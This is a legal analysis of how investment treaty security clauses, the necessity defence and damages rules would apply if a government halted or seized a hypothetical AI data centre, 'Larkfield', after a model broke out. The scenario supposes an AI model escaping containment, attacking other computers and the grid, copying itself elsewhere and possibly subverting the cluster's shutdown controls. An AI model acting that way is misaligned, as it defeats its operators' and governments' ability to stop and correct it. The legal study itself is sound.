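The *Devas* figure of 60 per cent was a rough estimate, and a tribunal would find it even harder to put a percentage on an AI shutdown. Suppose the government halted Larkfield because of the breakout and then gave its electricity to a nearby city that was short of power. Only stopping the model would serve a security purpose. If the model was contained after two months but the chips stayed off for a year because the city still needed the power, a tribunal could more sensibly divide the loss by time and make the state pay for the last ten months.

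### What deference looks like

Global Telecom, an Egyptian company, invested in a new Canadian mobile operator in 2008. It held mostly non-voting shares because Canada limited foreign control of telecoms companies. Canada later relaxed that limit, but a national security review impeded Global Telecom's attempt to convert its shares into voting ones. Its claim that Canada had treated it unfairly failed in 2020. According to White & Case, the tribunal deferred significantly to Canada's security decision.

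A government can therefore win a security dispute because the tribunal defers to it, even if the tribunal applies no exception. But Canada had only kept an investor from gaining more control of a company, and a tribunal might look more closely at an order that stopped a working business overnight.

In 2024 the tribunal in *Seda v. Colombia* went further, applying a security exception and dismissing American investors' claims. Colombian prosecutors had seized land near Medellín where the investors were building a hotel and homes, because they suspected that the land had past links to organised crime. The investors claimed under the trade agreement between the United States and Colombia, which has a self-judging security clause. A footnote adds that if a state invokes the clause in an investment arbitration, the tribunal "shall find that the exception applies".

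That footnote leaves a state with almost nothing to prove. A tribunal might still reject an obviously dishonest invocation, since states must perform their treaties in good faith, but the investor would be arguing against very plain wording. The United States' agreements with Peru and South Korea have the same footnote. Most treaties do not, so *Seda* is weaker authority for a clause like Rwanda's and no authority for one like Argentina's.

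### The Dutch intervention at Nexperia

Nexperia, Wingtech's Dutch subsidiary, makes inexpensive chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Dutch government's emergency order against it is the closest thing so far to a takeover of an AI facility on security grounds. According to the economics minister, Karremans (2025), in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, the main steps were these:

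- **18 September 2025.** The ministry received reports that money, technology and know-how were moving improperly to a foreign company that Nexperia's chief executive controlled. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink its European sites.
- **30 September.** The minister issued the order, five days after deciding to do so in principle.
- **1 and 2 October.** Several Nexperia executives went to the Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court for company disputes. It suspended the chief executive.
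- **4 October.** China announced export controls aimed specifically at Nexperia.
- **7 October.** After a two-day hearing, the court decided to keep the suspension, appoint a director with a casting vote and place all but one of the shares under an administrator.
- **19 November.** With Dutch officials in Beijing for talks, the government suspended the order.

The minister kept the order confidential until third parties revealed it on 12 October, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025).

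For one year, the order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or staff, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold* adds that the state could block or reverse company decisions that might harm Nexperia or Europe's chip supply. The order did not transfer ownership or put officials in the factories, and normal production could continue.

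The legal basis was the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. It lets a minister order an owner to keep goods available "in preparation for" emergencies. Members of parliament asked which emergency the minister meant. He replied that a serious threat to economic security could count (Verouden, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2025, *Vragen van de leden Verouden, Kouwenhoven en Saris*). The law required only that an emergency be conceivable, not that a specific one be in sight. He also said the government had examined other measures and found this the only suitable and proportionate one.

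That is a broad reading of a law that Parliament passed with war in mind, and Wolters Kluwer argue that it stretches the words beyond their traditional meaning. They doubt that this alone would breach the standard of fair and equitable treatment, because a tribunal would look for blatant or malicious misuse of domestic law.

The Netherlands' bigger problem is that its investment treaty with China contains no security exception, so a tribunal could accept all of the minister's concerns and still find a breach. *Wingtech pursues international arbitration against Dutch state over Nexperia seizure* (Sterling, 2026) reports that Wingtech served notice on 15 October 2025, starting a six-month settlement period. The $8 billion Wingtech may claim is about 24 times Nexperia's 2024 profit of $331 million.

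The settlement period ended in April 2026. In May the company was still preparing its case, according to Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference*. In June, Intelligence Online's *Le fabricant de puces chinois Wingtech prépare sa riposte contre l'État néerlandais* (2026) reported that the company had hired lawyers based in Hong Kong. No registered arbitration is publicly known.

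The order was in force for only fifty days, but Wingtech has not regained control. The government has suspended the order without revoking it, according to Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026), and the court's measures have continued. In February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into how Nexperia had been run since late 2023. This November the court's administrator proposed that Wingtech keep the Chinese business but give up majority control of the rest to outside investors. Wingtech called the plan an expropriation, 刘 and 任 report in *海盗嘴脸！荷兰安世向中企“索赔20亿美元* (2026). Later that month the court imposed new restrictions, with penalties of up to €300 million, and told Wingtech to withdraw a lawsuit it had filed in China, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Wingtech plans to appeal.

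Onno Hennis, a lawyer quoted by Techzine, thinks the state could argue that the court caused more of the damage than the minister did. This argument helps the Netherlands but is incomplete, because a state is also responsible for what its courts do. The stronger argument is that Nexperia's own executives asked the court to act, and that a court does not usually breach a treaty by settling a company dispute fairly.

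A similar order at Larkfield could stop the parent from moving model weights abroad, replacing key engineers or deleting logs. It would preserve evidence at little cost, but it would not by itself stop a model that was attacking other computers, because the chips would keep running. The government would also need to order a halt, which would make the owner's losses much larger.

The Dutch experience also suggests that a government should check the treaty before relying on "security" as a justification. The minister told parliament that he had considered the legal risks in advance. He may well have been right to act anyway, but the available legal defences did not cover all his reasons for acting.

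### Huawei in Sweden, Hikvision in Canada

Sweden's telecoms regulator excluded Huawei equipment from new 5G networks in October 2020 and gave operators until January 2025 to remove existing Huawei equipment. Huawei challenged the decision in the Swedish courts and lost, then filed a claim at ICSID in 2022. White & Case listed the case as still under way in spring 2026, and no award is public. Sweden's 1982 treaty with China, like the Dutch one, has no security exception. An award could therefore show how much deference a tribunal gives to a technology ban when the treaty does not require any.

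Huawei also gave Britain notice of a dispute over a similar ban. But Saliba notes that Britain's treaty with China allows arbitration only over the amount of compensation for an expropriation, so Huawei could not easily bring a claim for unfair treatment. A Chinese owner of a facility like Larkfield in Britain would have the same difficulty.

Canada ordered Hikvision to close its Canadian business because it feared that Chinese law could oblige the camera maker to help state security agencies. Hikvision has challenged the order in Canada's Federal Court. It also threatened a claim under the treaty between Canada and China, but no arbitration is publicly known.

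That treaty is much better for the host state than the Swedish or Dutch one. Its security clause is self-judging, but applies only in particular situations, such as arms traffic and emergencies in international relations. The treaty also excludes from arbitration Canada's decisions on whether to permit an investment after a national security review. Hikvision might argue that this exclusion does not apply because Canada closed an existing investment rather than refusing to permit one. If that argument failed, the tribunal would not consider the evidence about espionage.

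### Is an accident a security matter?

All three of these ongoing disputes involve a Chinese owner and a fear of what that owner or the Chinese government might do. A loss-of-control accident, by contrast, need not involve a foreign government, and Larkfield's owner may be as alarmed as the ministers are. White & Case's list of AI risks that might lead states to act on security grounds covers data, exports, biased content and military use, but not an AI system that escapes its operator's control.

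On the narrow reading, essential security means defence against military and foreign threats. The trade agreement between Canada and the European Union supports this reading. Its clause lets a state judge for itself what is necessary, but only for measures connected with arms and military supply, nuclear materials, or "war or other emergency in international relations". The WTO panel on Russia held that a tribunal could decide whether an emergency in international relations existed, and described such an emergency in terms of armed conflict, heightened tension or general instability. A model that broke into a few foreign companies' servers would probably not create one, but a model that disabled another country's power grid might, because it could cause a real crisis between the two governments.

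The two Indian cases also give the narrow reading some support. If railways and public utilities were not security purposes in *Devas*, an owner could argue that protecting a railway's computers from a faulty model is not one either. The comparison is weak, though, because India wanted spectrum to improve civilian services, whereas the government at Larkfield would be trying to stop an attack on them.

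The broad reading covers serious threats to the public from any source. Several kinds of treaty wording support it:

- The American treaty with Argentina also permits measures necessary for "public order", and tribunals in the Argentine crisis cases accepted that its security clause could extend to an economic collapse.
- The Mauritian treaty in *Devas* protected action directed to public health, which might matter if a model had disabled hospitals.
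- Japan's 2002 treaty with South Korea covers an emergency inside the country as well as one in international relations.

*Seda* also helps here, because organised crime is mainly a domestic threat. In the ruling on Russia, the panel also said that essential security includes keeping law and public order at home. Governments have meanwhile been applying the idea more widely. If losing a supply of cheap car chips can threaten Dutch security, surely losing control of a system that can break into the electricity grid can too.

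The best objection is that this could turn every industrial accident into a security matter. A chemical leak can kill thousands of people, but few lawyers would call an order to close the plant a defence of essential security. States have other protection in such cases, including the police powers doctrine. If a self-judging clause covered every serious danger, the state could end the case by invoking it, and investors would have very little protection in an emergency.

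A reasonable test is what the danger threatens, regardless of who caused it. An AI system that can get into defence networks or shut down power across a region endangers the state's ability to function, as a hostile army would, while a model that leaks customer records does not. But ministers must act before they know which kind of model they have. On the first night at Larkfield, they could not rule out that a foreign government had stolen the model or was directing it. That uncertainty should justify a short halt under most open-ended clauses. If the logs showed six months later that the incident was a contained accident that had reached three university servers, the security argument for keeping the site closed would be weak.

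| Treaty | What its security clause covers | Who judges the need for the measure | A serious accident at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States–Argentina | Public order and essential security | Tribunal | Probably covered, if the halt was necessary |
| United States–Rwanda; CPTPP | Essential security, with no list of situations | State, in good faith | Probably covered |
| United States–Colombia | The same, with the *Seda* footnote | State, with almost no review | Almost certainly covered |
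| Canada–European Union | Military supply, nuclear materials, war and international emergencies | State, but a tribunal may check that the situation is on the list | Doubtful without an international crisis |
| China–Netherlands | No clause | Nobody | Not covered |

The clause would protect a seizure as well as a halt, if the seizure met the clause's conditions. That could be very valuable to a government, because the police powers doctrine is much weaker when the state takes possession. But officials would have to connect each step to the danger. Keeping the chips to train a government model would be hard to justify that way, unless ministers could plausibly say that national security required it. A government in a race to build advanced AI might say so. Under a self-judging clause, the owner would then have to prove that the ministers did not believe their own claim.

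## Would the defence of necessity succeed?

A state whose treaty has no security clause can still plead necessity, a defence under general international law. It excuses a state that could escape a grave and imminent danger only by breaking an obligation. The defence might cover the first days of a halt at Larkfield, while the model was attacking other computers and nobody knew how to contain it. It would probably not cover a halt of many months, and even a state that proved necessity might have to compensate the owner.

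### Five conditions

The standard version of the defence is Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and tribunals generally accept that Article 25 reflects rules binding on every state. The state must meet all five conditions:

1. It was protecting an essential interest.
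2. A grave and imminent peril threatened that interest.
3. Its action was the only way to protect the interest.
4. The action did not seriously harm an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community.
5. The state had not contributed to the situation itself.

A state also cannot use the defence if its treaty rules it out.

Britain had a good case for necessity in 1967, when the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and its oil threatened the English coast. After other attempts failed, the government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification, and no state protested.

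### How certain must the danger be?

Hungary's case was harder to make than one based on a visible oil slick, because it relied on predictions. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its share and then abandoned the dam at Nagymaros, arguing that the project threatened wildlife, groundwater and Budapest's drinking water. The International Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in 1997, in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case.

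The court accepted that the environment was an essential interest, but held that "mere apprehension" of a possible peril is not enough. A distant danger can count as imminent, but only if the evidence at the time shows that it is certain and inevitable. Hungary could not show that, because much of the predicted harm depended on how the power plant would operate, which the two countries had not yet settled. A committee of Hungary's own Academy of Sciences had reported that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the Gabčíkovo section was complete.

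Hungary also had other options. It could have dumped gravel below the Nagymaros dam to limit erosion, or treated river water for Budapest. Treatment would have cost more, but that did not matter. The court reached these conclusions without deciding which country's scientists were right.

A government that shut every large cluster because advanced AI might one day escape human control would have much the same problem as Hungary, because although many experts take that danger seriously, few could prove to a court that it was certain. Larkfield's government can at least point to an actual breakout. It does not know how far the model has spread, but a state can act under some uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Logs showing that the model was still spreading, and had reached a company that controls part of the electricity grid, would probably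 be enough. A break-in at a few unimportant servers might not be grave enough.

This rule suits AI less well than rivers, because a government that waited for proof that a model would cause a disaster might have no time left to stop it. Hungary could have kept monitoring the Danube for years. Necessity is therefore a poor defence for precautionary measures, even sensible ones.

### One crisis, opposite awards

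Most of the investment awards on necessity come from Argentina's financial crisis. In the 1990s Argentina fixed the peso to the dollar, sold its gas utilities and promised investors tariffs calculated in dollars. In December 2001 the government froze bank deposits, and dozens of people died in riots. In January 2002 it ended the fixed exchange rate and converted the tariffs into pesos at one peso to the dollar. The peso soon lost more than two thirds of its value.

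American investors brought claims under the United States' treaty with Argentina. Argentina pleaded both the customary defence and the treaty's security clause, Article XI. The results conflicted:

| Case | Did the emergency excuse Argentina? | Compensation awarded | Annulment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMS (2005) | No | $133 million | Committee criticised the reasoning but left the sum payable |
| LG&E (2006) | Yes, for about 17 months | $57 million for other periods | No ruling |
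| Enron (2007) | No | $106 million | Committee annulled the damages |
| Sempra (2007) | No | $128 million | Committee annulled the whole award |
| Continental Casualty (2008) | Yes, for most measures | $2.8 million | Committee upheld the award |

CMS, which owned part of a gas pipeline company, filed its claim in July 2001, and the tribunal issued its award in May 2005, according to IISD's *CMS v. Argentina* (2011). In the award, published by ICSID, the tribunal tested Argentina's use of Article XI against the conditions for necessity under customary international law. It found that the crisis was severe but had not caused total economic and social collapse, and that other countries had survived comparable crises by renegotiating or postponing their obligations. It also found that Argentina's own policies had contributed to the crisis.

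The *Enron* and *Sempra* tribunals reasoned much as the *CMS* tribunal had. Francisco Orrego Vicuña presided over all three, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent rulings would be.

In *LG&E*, the tribunal found that Article XI excused Argentina from December 2001 to April 2003. It accepted that the article can protect a state even if the state had several ways to respond to the crisis. The *Continental Casualty* tribunal borrowed a test from world trade law. A measure could be necessary if it contributed materially to its aim and the state had no reasonably available alternative that would have done less harm.

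The tribunals split over whether to read the conditions of the customary defence, Article 25, into the treaty clause, Article XI. Article XI limits what the state promised, so a measure it covers does not breach the treaty. Article 25 excuses a breach, so its conditions are stricter. Reading those conditions into Article XI leaves the clause with almost no purpose, because the state could have used the customary defence anyway. *Pandemics Emergency Measures and ISDS* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2020) points out that the tribunals that read the "only way" condition into Article XI ruled against Argentina, and those that did not ruled for it.

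Annulment committees, which cannot correct ordinary legal mistakes, also disagreed. The *CMS* committee found that the tribunal had made a manifest error by confusing the two rules, but thought it had no power to annul the award for that. The *Sempra* committee treated much the same error as a complete failure to apply Article XI, and annulled the award. The *Enron* committee objected that the tribunal had not decided what "only way" means in law, and had relied instead on an economist's opinion that other policies were available.

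The view of the *LG&E* and *Continental Casualty* tribunals is more convincing. If Larkfield were in Argentina and had an American owner, that view would help Argentina, but it would not help a state whose treaty has no clause like Article XI. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog, Argentina lost nearly all the disputes over the crisis, whichever treaty the investor used. *Urbaser v. Argentina* (2016), a water dispute under the Spanish treaty, is a rare example of a tribunal accepting the customary defence without such a clause.

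### No answer from the pandemic

During COVID-19, the most recent large test of emergency powers, governments closed businesses within days on incomplete evidence, as they might close Larkfield. Islam and Sarker expected many claims in which states would plead necessity, but no known award has decided whether the defence covers pandemic measures.

A dispute over Santiago's airport came fairly close to testing the defence. Two French companies, ADP and Vinci, held a 20-year concession through a Chilean company. When air traffic collapsed in 2020, the Chilean company asked the government for better terms or compensation, and the public works ministry replied that the company had accepted this risk. The shareholders claimed $428.2 million plus interest at ICSID, arguing that Chile had breached its treaty obligations by failing to keep their investment viable. Chile replied that a parallel domestic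 case barred the claim and that the treaty did not guarantee a profit. It does not appear to have relied on necessity, judging by the summary in Diario Oficial's *Aprueba avenimiento que se indica para el término del caso ADP International* (2026).

The tribunal held a hearing in June 2024 but never ruled on the merits. A month earlier, a domestic arbitration panel had decided that the pandemic had upset the balance of the concession contract and that the two sides had to renegotiate. A settlement signed in January 2026 gave the company 36 more months, during which its share of the airport's revenue would be 27 per cent instead of 22.4 per cent. The shareholders dropped the treaty claim, and neither side admitted liability.

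Even an award would have been of limited use for Larkfield, because ADP and Vinci mainly complained that the state had not rescued them, not that it had ordered them to stop. The settlement would also be hard to copy, because three extra years are valuable to an airport operator but not to the owner of chips that will be obsolete by then.

### Could the operator pause one model instead?

Two of the five conditions should be easy to meet at Larkfield. Protecting the electricity grid or people's lives is clearly an essential interest, since tribunals have accepted the environment and the economy as essential interests. A halt would also rarely do serious harm to another state's essential interests. The *CMS* tribunal found no such harm to the United States, although the treaty protected US investors. The answer might differ if a foreign government ran its hospitals or air defences on Larkfield's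 chips.

The "only way" condition is much harder to meet. Lightfoot and colleagues think necessity is unlikely to be a reliable defence for technology regulation, because less restrictive options are usually available. They are probably right about ordinary rules on data or online content, but in an emergency some of those options may not work, at least at first.

The operator could pause the one training run and leave the other chips working, or cut the site's connection to the outside world. Either would normally be better for the owner than a full halt. But if the model had got into the software that manages the cluster, the operator could not be sure that a pause command would work. The government might then have to cut the power to the whole site.

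Suppose engineers thought that pausing the run had a 70 per cent chance of containing the model, and a full halt 98 per cent. On a strict reading, the halt was not the only way to contain the model, so the defence fails. But it would be odd to require a state to accept a 30 per cent chance of a continuing attack on its grid. The *Enron* committee raised the question of whether an option that is less likely to work counts as an alternative, but did not settle it. A tribunal should ask whether the alternative would have given adequate protection.

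The answer could change within days, because a halt of the whole site would no longer be the only way to avert the danger once engineers had isolated the affected hall and checked the others. The government could not justify a full halt by the expense of supervising a partial restart, since the cost of treating river water did not excuse Hungary. It might also have to show that asking for help would not have worked, for example if the home state could have ordered the parent company to stop the run.

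If the model had already copied itself to other data centres, the government would need evidence that Larkfield was still directing the attack or supplying most of its computing power.

The defence is weakest when a state expropriates a cluster, which may be when a government needs it most. The breach in such cases is usually the failure to pay, and once officials control the building, refusing to pay the owner does not make anyone safer. A very poor state might argue that paying would ruin it, but Britain could hardly argue that about Larkfield.

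If a halt was the only way to stop a grave and imminent danger, it was probably not arbitrary or disproportionate, so the state would not need to plead necessity against a claim of unfair treatment. Necessity could matter more if ministers had signed an undertaking never to restrict training at the site. Some treaties contain an "umbrella clause", which can make breaking such an undertaking a breach of the treaty. An emergency halt would break the undertaking, and necessity might excuse the breach.

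### Did the state help to create the danger?

A state's contribution to the emergency defeats the defence only if it was substantial. Tribunals can disagree about this even when judging the same events. The *CMS* tribunal blamed Argentina's policies, while the *LG&E* tribunal saw no serious evidence that Argentina had contributed to the crisis.

Planning permission and a grid connection for Larkfield would probably be too remote from the breakout to count as a contribution to it by the state. A subsidy is a slightly harder case, because the cluster might not exist without it, but paying for a building does not cause a fault in a model that someone later trains there. An operating licence would matter more if the regulator had examined and approved the particular risk.

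Hungary lost partly because it had agreed early in 1989 to speed up work on the dams, then stopped work about three months later. Larkfield's government would be in a similar position if it had pressed the operator to finish training sooner, or had asked for a model that was good at breaking into computers and then waived the rules on isolating it.

Failing to act can also count as contributing to the emergency. The owner might argue that Britain rejected the NC12 amendment, which would have required data centres to install shutdown equipment, and so left itself with cruder options. This argument is not very strong, because the lack of equipment would not have caused the breakout. It would be stronger if regulators had known that the site had no working way to stop a single model but had still allowed training to continue.

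### When the danger passes

Under Article 27 of the same articles, necessity suspends an obligation without ending it. The state must comply again once the danger has passed, and may have to comply in part as the danger fades. A government might therefore have to let most of Larkfield restart while keeping one hall closed.

*Continental Casualty* shows how this can work even under a treaty clause. The tribunal excused nearly everything Argentina did during the crisis, but not its restructuring of some treasury bills in December 2004, when conditions had improved. The company received compensation only for that restructuring.

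Article 27 also leaves open whether the state must compensate for "material loss" that the excused act caused. The *CMS* tribunal thought it must, because otherwise the investor would bear the whole cost of protecting the state. It noted that Argentina's own expert could imagine an investor having a claim once a crisis was over. Hungary, too, had acknowledged that necessity would not free it from compensating its partner. The *LG&E* tribunal disagreed and made the investors bear their losses for the 17 months.

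The annulment committee in *CMS* suggested a sensible way to distinguish Article XI from the customary defence. While Article XI applies, the state has not breached the treaty, so it owes nothing. Compensation under Article 27 can arise only under the customary defence, which excuses a breach. The best objection is that tribunals mostly award money, so an excuse is worth very little if the state must still pay full compensation. A tribunal might compromise by ordering less than the full amount. The *CMS* tribunal said it would take the crisis into account when it set compensation.

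Suppose a halt at Larkfield cost the owner $50 million a day and lasted 90 days, but the danger ended on day 20. If the whole halt would otherwise have breached the treaty, the *LG&E* approach would excuse the state from paying the first $1 billion and leave it liable for the other $3.5 billion. If a tribunal required compensation for the excused period as well, the state could owe up to $4.5 billion, even though it had proved that it had no other way to stop the model.

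## How much might a government have to pay?

If a tribunal found that a 30-day halt at Larkfield had breached a treaty, the owner could claim about $1.2 billion, based on published costs from 2025 and 2026. A wrongful one-year halt could cost more than ten times that amount, nearly as much as closing the site permanently. Several deductions could reduce the award, especially if the operator had helped cause the breakout.

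### Full reparation

In 1922 Poland took over a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's world court, ruled on the compensation in 1928. *Revisiting the Chorzów Factory Standard of Reparation* (Torres, 2021) quotes the judgment's central rule, that reparation must "wipe out all the consequences" of an illegal act as far as possible. A tribunal that follows this rule orders the state to pay the difference between the owner's actual position and the position the owner would have been in without the breach.

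Treaties usually set compensation for a lawful expropriation at the investment's market value just before the taking became public. They rarely specify compensation for unfair treatment, so tribunals tend to apply the Chorzów rule to whatever loss the unfair treatment caused, which can be nothing, as in the Eco Oro case.

Tribunals mostly value a business in one of two ways. The discounted cash flow method forecasts the income the business would have earned and reduces each future sum, because money due later is worth less and may never arrive. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, $110 due in a year is worth $100 today. The other method adds up what the investor has spent. That total is much easier to prove, but it does not reflect whether the money was well spent.

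### When a forecast is too speculative

Tribunals refuse to use forecasts when they would have to guess too much. The award in ICSID's *Tethyan Copper Company Pty Limited v. Islamic Republic of Pakistan* (2019) describes several examples. In *Vivendi v. Argentina*, the investor had never made a profit while it ran a water concession. It could have relied on the record of similar businesses, whether its own or other companies', but it didn't provide enough evidence. In *Khan Resources v. Mongolia*, it was unclear how the company would have financed its mine, or whether it would still have been involved when production began. The tribunal relied instead on past offers to buy the mine and the company's shares.

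The tribunal in *Rusoro v. Venezuela* listed conditions for using the method, and expected an investor to meet most of them:

- a record of financial performance
- reliable projections, ideally from a business plan that predates the dispute
- reasonably certain prices for what the business sells
- secure financing
- a discount rate that properly reflects the risk of investing in the country
- light regulation, or regulation with predictable effects

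Larkfield's rental business should meet enough of these. It has signed contracts, and its parent could use the accounts of its other clusters. Prices and regulation would be harder, since chip rents can fall quickly and governments are still deciding how to control AI.

The parent might also claim the profits it expected from the model in training. That claim could be enormous, but it would probably fail because nobody has sold the model and the parent might never have been able to release it safely.

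### The $4 billion mine that nobody had built

Tethyan, a joint venture between the mining companies Barrick and Antofagasta, explored a huge copper and gold deposit at Reko Diq in Pakistan. In 2011 the province of Balochistan refused it a mining lease, and the tribunal found that the province wanted to develop a mine of its own. The tribunal ordered Pakistan to pay $4.087 billion in damages, $1.753 billion in interest and almost $62 million in costs, according to Debevoise & Plimpton (2019), Tethyan's lawyers. IISD's *Tribunal finds Pakistan breached FET, expropriation and non-impairment obligations* (2019) puts the original investment at $150 million. The company said it had invested more than $220 million, according to Arab News' *World Bank court orders Pakistan to pay $5.8 billion damages* (2019). The damages were about 19 to 27 times Tethyan's investment, depending on which figure is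 used.

The tribunal found that the mine would have opened and made money, and that it could estimate the profits with reasonable confidence. It relied on a detailed feasibility study and on the owners' experience of running mines elsewhere. The tribunal was generous to the company, which had no lease, no final agreement with the government and no completed financing.

Tethyan's expert used a "modern" version of the cash flow method. The ordinary version discounts every year's income at one rate that includes an allowance for risk. Over fifty years, that allowance compounds until distant income is worth almost nothing. The modern version adjusts each price and cost for its own risk, partly by using forward prices for metals, and then discounts only for time. Using this method, the expert valued Tethyan's share at $8.5 billion, which the tribunal cut by more than half to account for risks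 such as security problems and the chance that the licence would not be renewed.

*A new paradigm for damage claim valuation?* (Palomino and Duquesne, 2020) points out that the ordinary method gave a negative value. This overstates the contrast with the modern method, because Pakistan's experts had relied on calculations from 2010 without updating them. When Tethyan's expert updated one of those calculations to 2011 prices, it came to $3.02 billion. Pakistan also tried to remove an arbitrator, partly because he was counsel in another case involving the modern method, according to *Fear of the unknown*. The attempt failed. In 2022 Pakistan settled, and Barrick returned to the project.

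This argument about method would matter much less at Larkfield. A dollar due in fifty years is worth less than one cent today at a discount rate of 10 per cent, but 37 cents at 2 per cent. A dollar due in three years is worth 75 cents at the higher rate and 94 cents at the lower. A cluster's owner also spends most of the money before the first customer arrives, so the forecast rent should be fairly close to what the owner spent.

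### Working out the claim

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a data centre costs about $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for everything else. In June, investment analysts at Bernstein, who also count the power used for cooling, put the cost at $47.3 billion per gigawatt for Nvidia's newest chips, according to 卜's *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. 金融界's *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026) reports that by October Bernstein's estimates ranged from $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion, depending on the chips. The estimate for a data centre with Nvidia chips had fallen by about a sixth in four months, so lawyers would argue hard over the valuation date.

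Suppose that Larkfield cost $44 billion and that the order arrives just after it opens, when its chips are most valuable. The other inputs are these:

- **Rent.** Operators rarely publish what a whole cluster earns, so assume that rent just covers costs. Epoch AI puts the cost of owning and running a 1-gigawatt site at $8.5 billion a year, including a normal return on capital. Over five years that is $42.5 billion.
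- **Ageing.** As assumed earlier, the chips last five years and earn 30 per cent less each year than the year before.
- **Running costs.** Assume $1 billion a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that electricity makes up about $0.6 billion of this.
- **The site.** Assume that the land, building and grid connection would sell for $10 billion after five years.
- **Discount rate.** Assume 10 per cent, with each year's money arriving at the end of the year.

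| Year | Rent ($bn) | Running costs ($bn) | Income left ($bn) | Value at opening ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3 | 1.0 | 14.3 | 13.0 |
| 2 | 10.7 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 1.0 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Sale of the site | | | 10.0 | 6.2 |
| **Total** | | | | **36.7** |

In a 30-day halt, the owner would lose $1.26 billion of first-year rent and save about $0.05 billion in electricity, which leaves a claim of $1.2 billion. The saving is small because most of the cost of a cluster is hardware rather than power.

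In a one-year halt, the owner loses $15.3 billion in rent and saves $0.6 billion in electricity, so the claim is $14.7 billion. If the first three months of the halt were lawful because engineers needed that time to investigate, the claim falls to about $11 billion.

**Permanent closure.** The owner loses a business worth about $37 billion but can sell what remains. If the order bars all computing, so that the site fetches only $5 billion, and the chips sell for half their cost, or $15 billion, the claim is $17 billion. If the chips sold for more than about 60 per cent of their cost, closing Larkfield would cost less than leaving it idle for a year, because chips sold immediately can earn money elsewhere instead of ageing unused.

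If the state seized everything and kept it, the owner would have nothing to sell and could claim the full $37 billion. The money-spent method would give $44 billion, but a tribunal would be unlikely to award more than the business was worth.

The estimate depends most on the assumed rent. If customers had signed five-year contracts at a flat rate, a 30-day halt would cost $0.65 billion and a one-year halt $7.9 billion. If the contracts obliged customers to keep paying during a halt, they would bear most of the loss, and many of them would have no treaty claim. The estimate also depends on how long the chips last. Epoch AI's figure for annual cost rises to about $13 billion if the hardware lasts three years and drops to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

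### What could reduce the award?

A buyer would pay less for Larkfield knowing that a model had just broken out of it. Compensation must not be reduced because the unlawful order deterred buyers, but the owner has no right to be paid as if the fault had never existed. The *Tethyan* tribunal made deductions for weak security planning and for the cost of repairing environmental damage. If making Larkfield safe required $2 billion of new equipment, a tribunal should subtract that from the value of the business.

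The operator might have had to stop anyway. Any competent company would shut down at least part of a site while it looked for an escaped model. If the search would have taken ten days, the government's order caused only the other twenty days of a 30-day halt, and the claim falls from $1.2 billion to $0.8 billion.

An owner can also lose part of its compensation if its own fault contributed to the loss. The best-known example is *Yukos v. Russia*. Between 2003 and 2006 Russia drove the Yukos oil company into bankruptcy with huge tax demands. In 2014 a tribunal found that Russia had unlawfully expropriated the shareholders' investment, but also that Yukos had abused Russia's low-tax regions and the group had misused a tax treaty with Cyprus. It therefore cut the damages by 25 per cent. Sadowski (2014), in *Yukos and Contributory Fault*, calculates that this reduced the shareholders' award by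 $16.7 billion, to $50 billion.

IISD's *Yukos v. Russia* notes that an earlier tribunal with the same president had also chosen 25 per cent in *Occidental v. Ecuador*, where the oil company had transferred part of its contract without approval. In *MTD v. Chile* (2004), investors who had bought land without properly checking whether they could build on it had to bear half their loss. There is no formula for these percentages, so they are hard to predict.

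At Larkfield, lawfully training a powerful model would not count as fault, but skipping the tests that would have shown the model could reach the internet probably would. A 25 per cent cut would reduce the $0.8 billion claim to $0.6 billion. If the operator had switched off the isolation system to save time, the cut could be much larger. The tribunal would have to avoid counting the same fault twice, once in a lower value for the site and again in the owner's share of the blame.

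An investor also has to take reasonable steps to limit its loss. The owner of an idle cluster could move its training runs to another site, or ship the chips to one if the government allowed it. An owner that refused a sensible offer for the chips and then claimed a full year's rent would probably not recover all of it. Quinn Emanuel points out that a campus tied to its grid connection and permits generally can't move, so the owner's chances to limit its loss are mostly in the hardware and the computing work.

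Insurance is less likely to reduce what the state owes. If a policy covered the interruption, the insurer would often take over the owner's claim. The treaty between the United States and Rwanda expressly bars the state from arguing that insurance has already compensated the investor.

### Interest, fees and collection

Interest can add a lot because arbitration is slow. In *Tethyan* it came to 43 per cent of the damages over nearly eight years. A $1.2 billion award against Larkfield's government would grow to about $1.5 billion over four years at 5 per cent annual compound interest.

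Legal fees are small by comparison, though they can reach tens of millions of dollars in a large case. A state that wins may not get its fees back. ICSID (2024) studied 80 awards that ordered one side to pay costs and nothing else. The losing side paid voluntarily in 36 per cent of them.

States pay damages more reliably. The same study is the source of the widely quoted figure that states pay or settle about 90 per cent of the time. ICSID's staff had information on 151 damages awards made by the end of 2021, and about 100 of them, or 66 per cent, had ended in voluntary payment or a settlement. The study gets to 90 per cent by leaving out 40 awards, mostly ones where the investor was still trying to collect. The state had not paid in those cases, so the 90 per cent figure overstates compliance. The study also counted a partial payment as success if the investor was satisfied.

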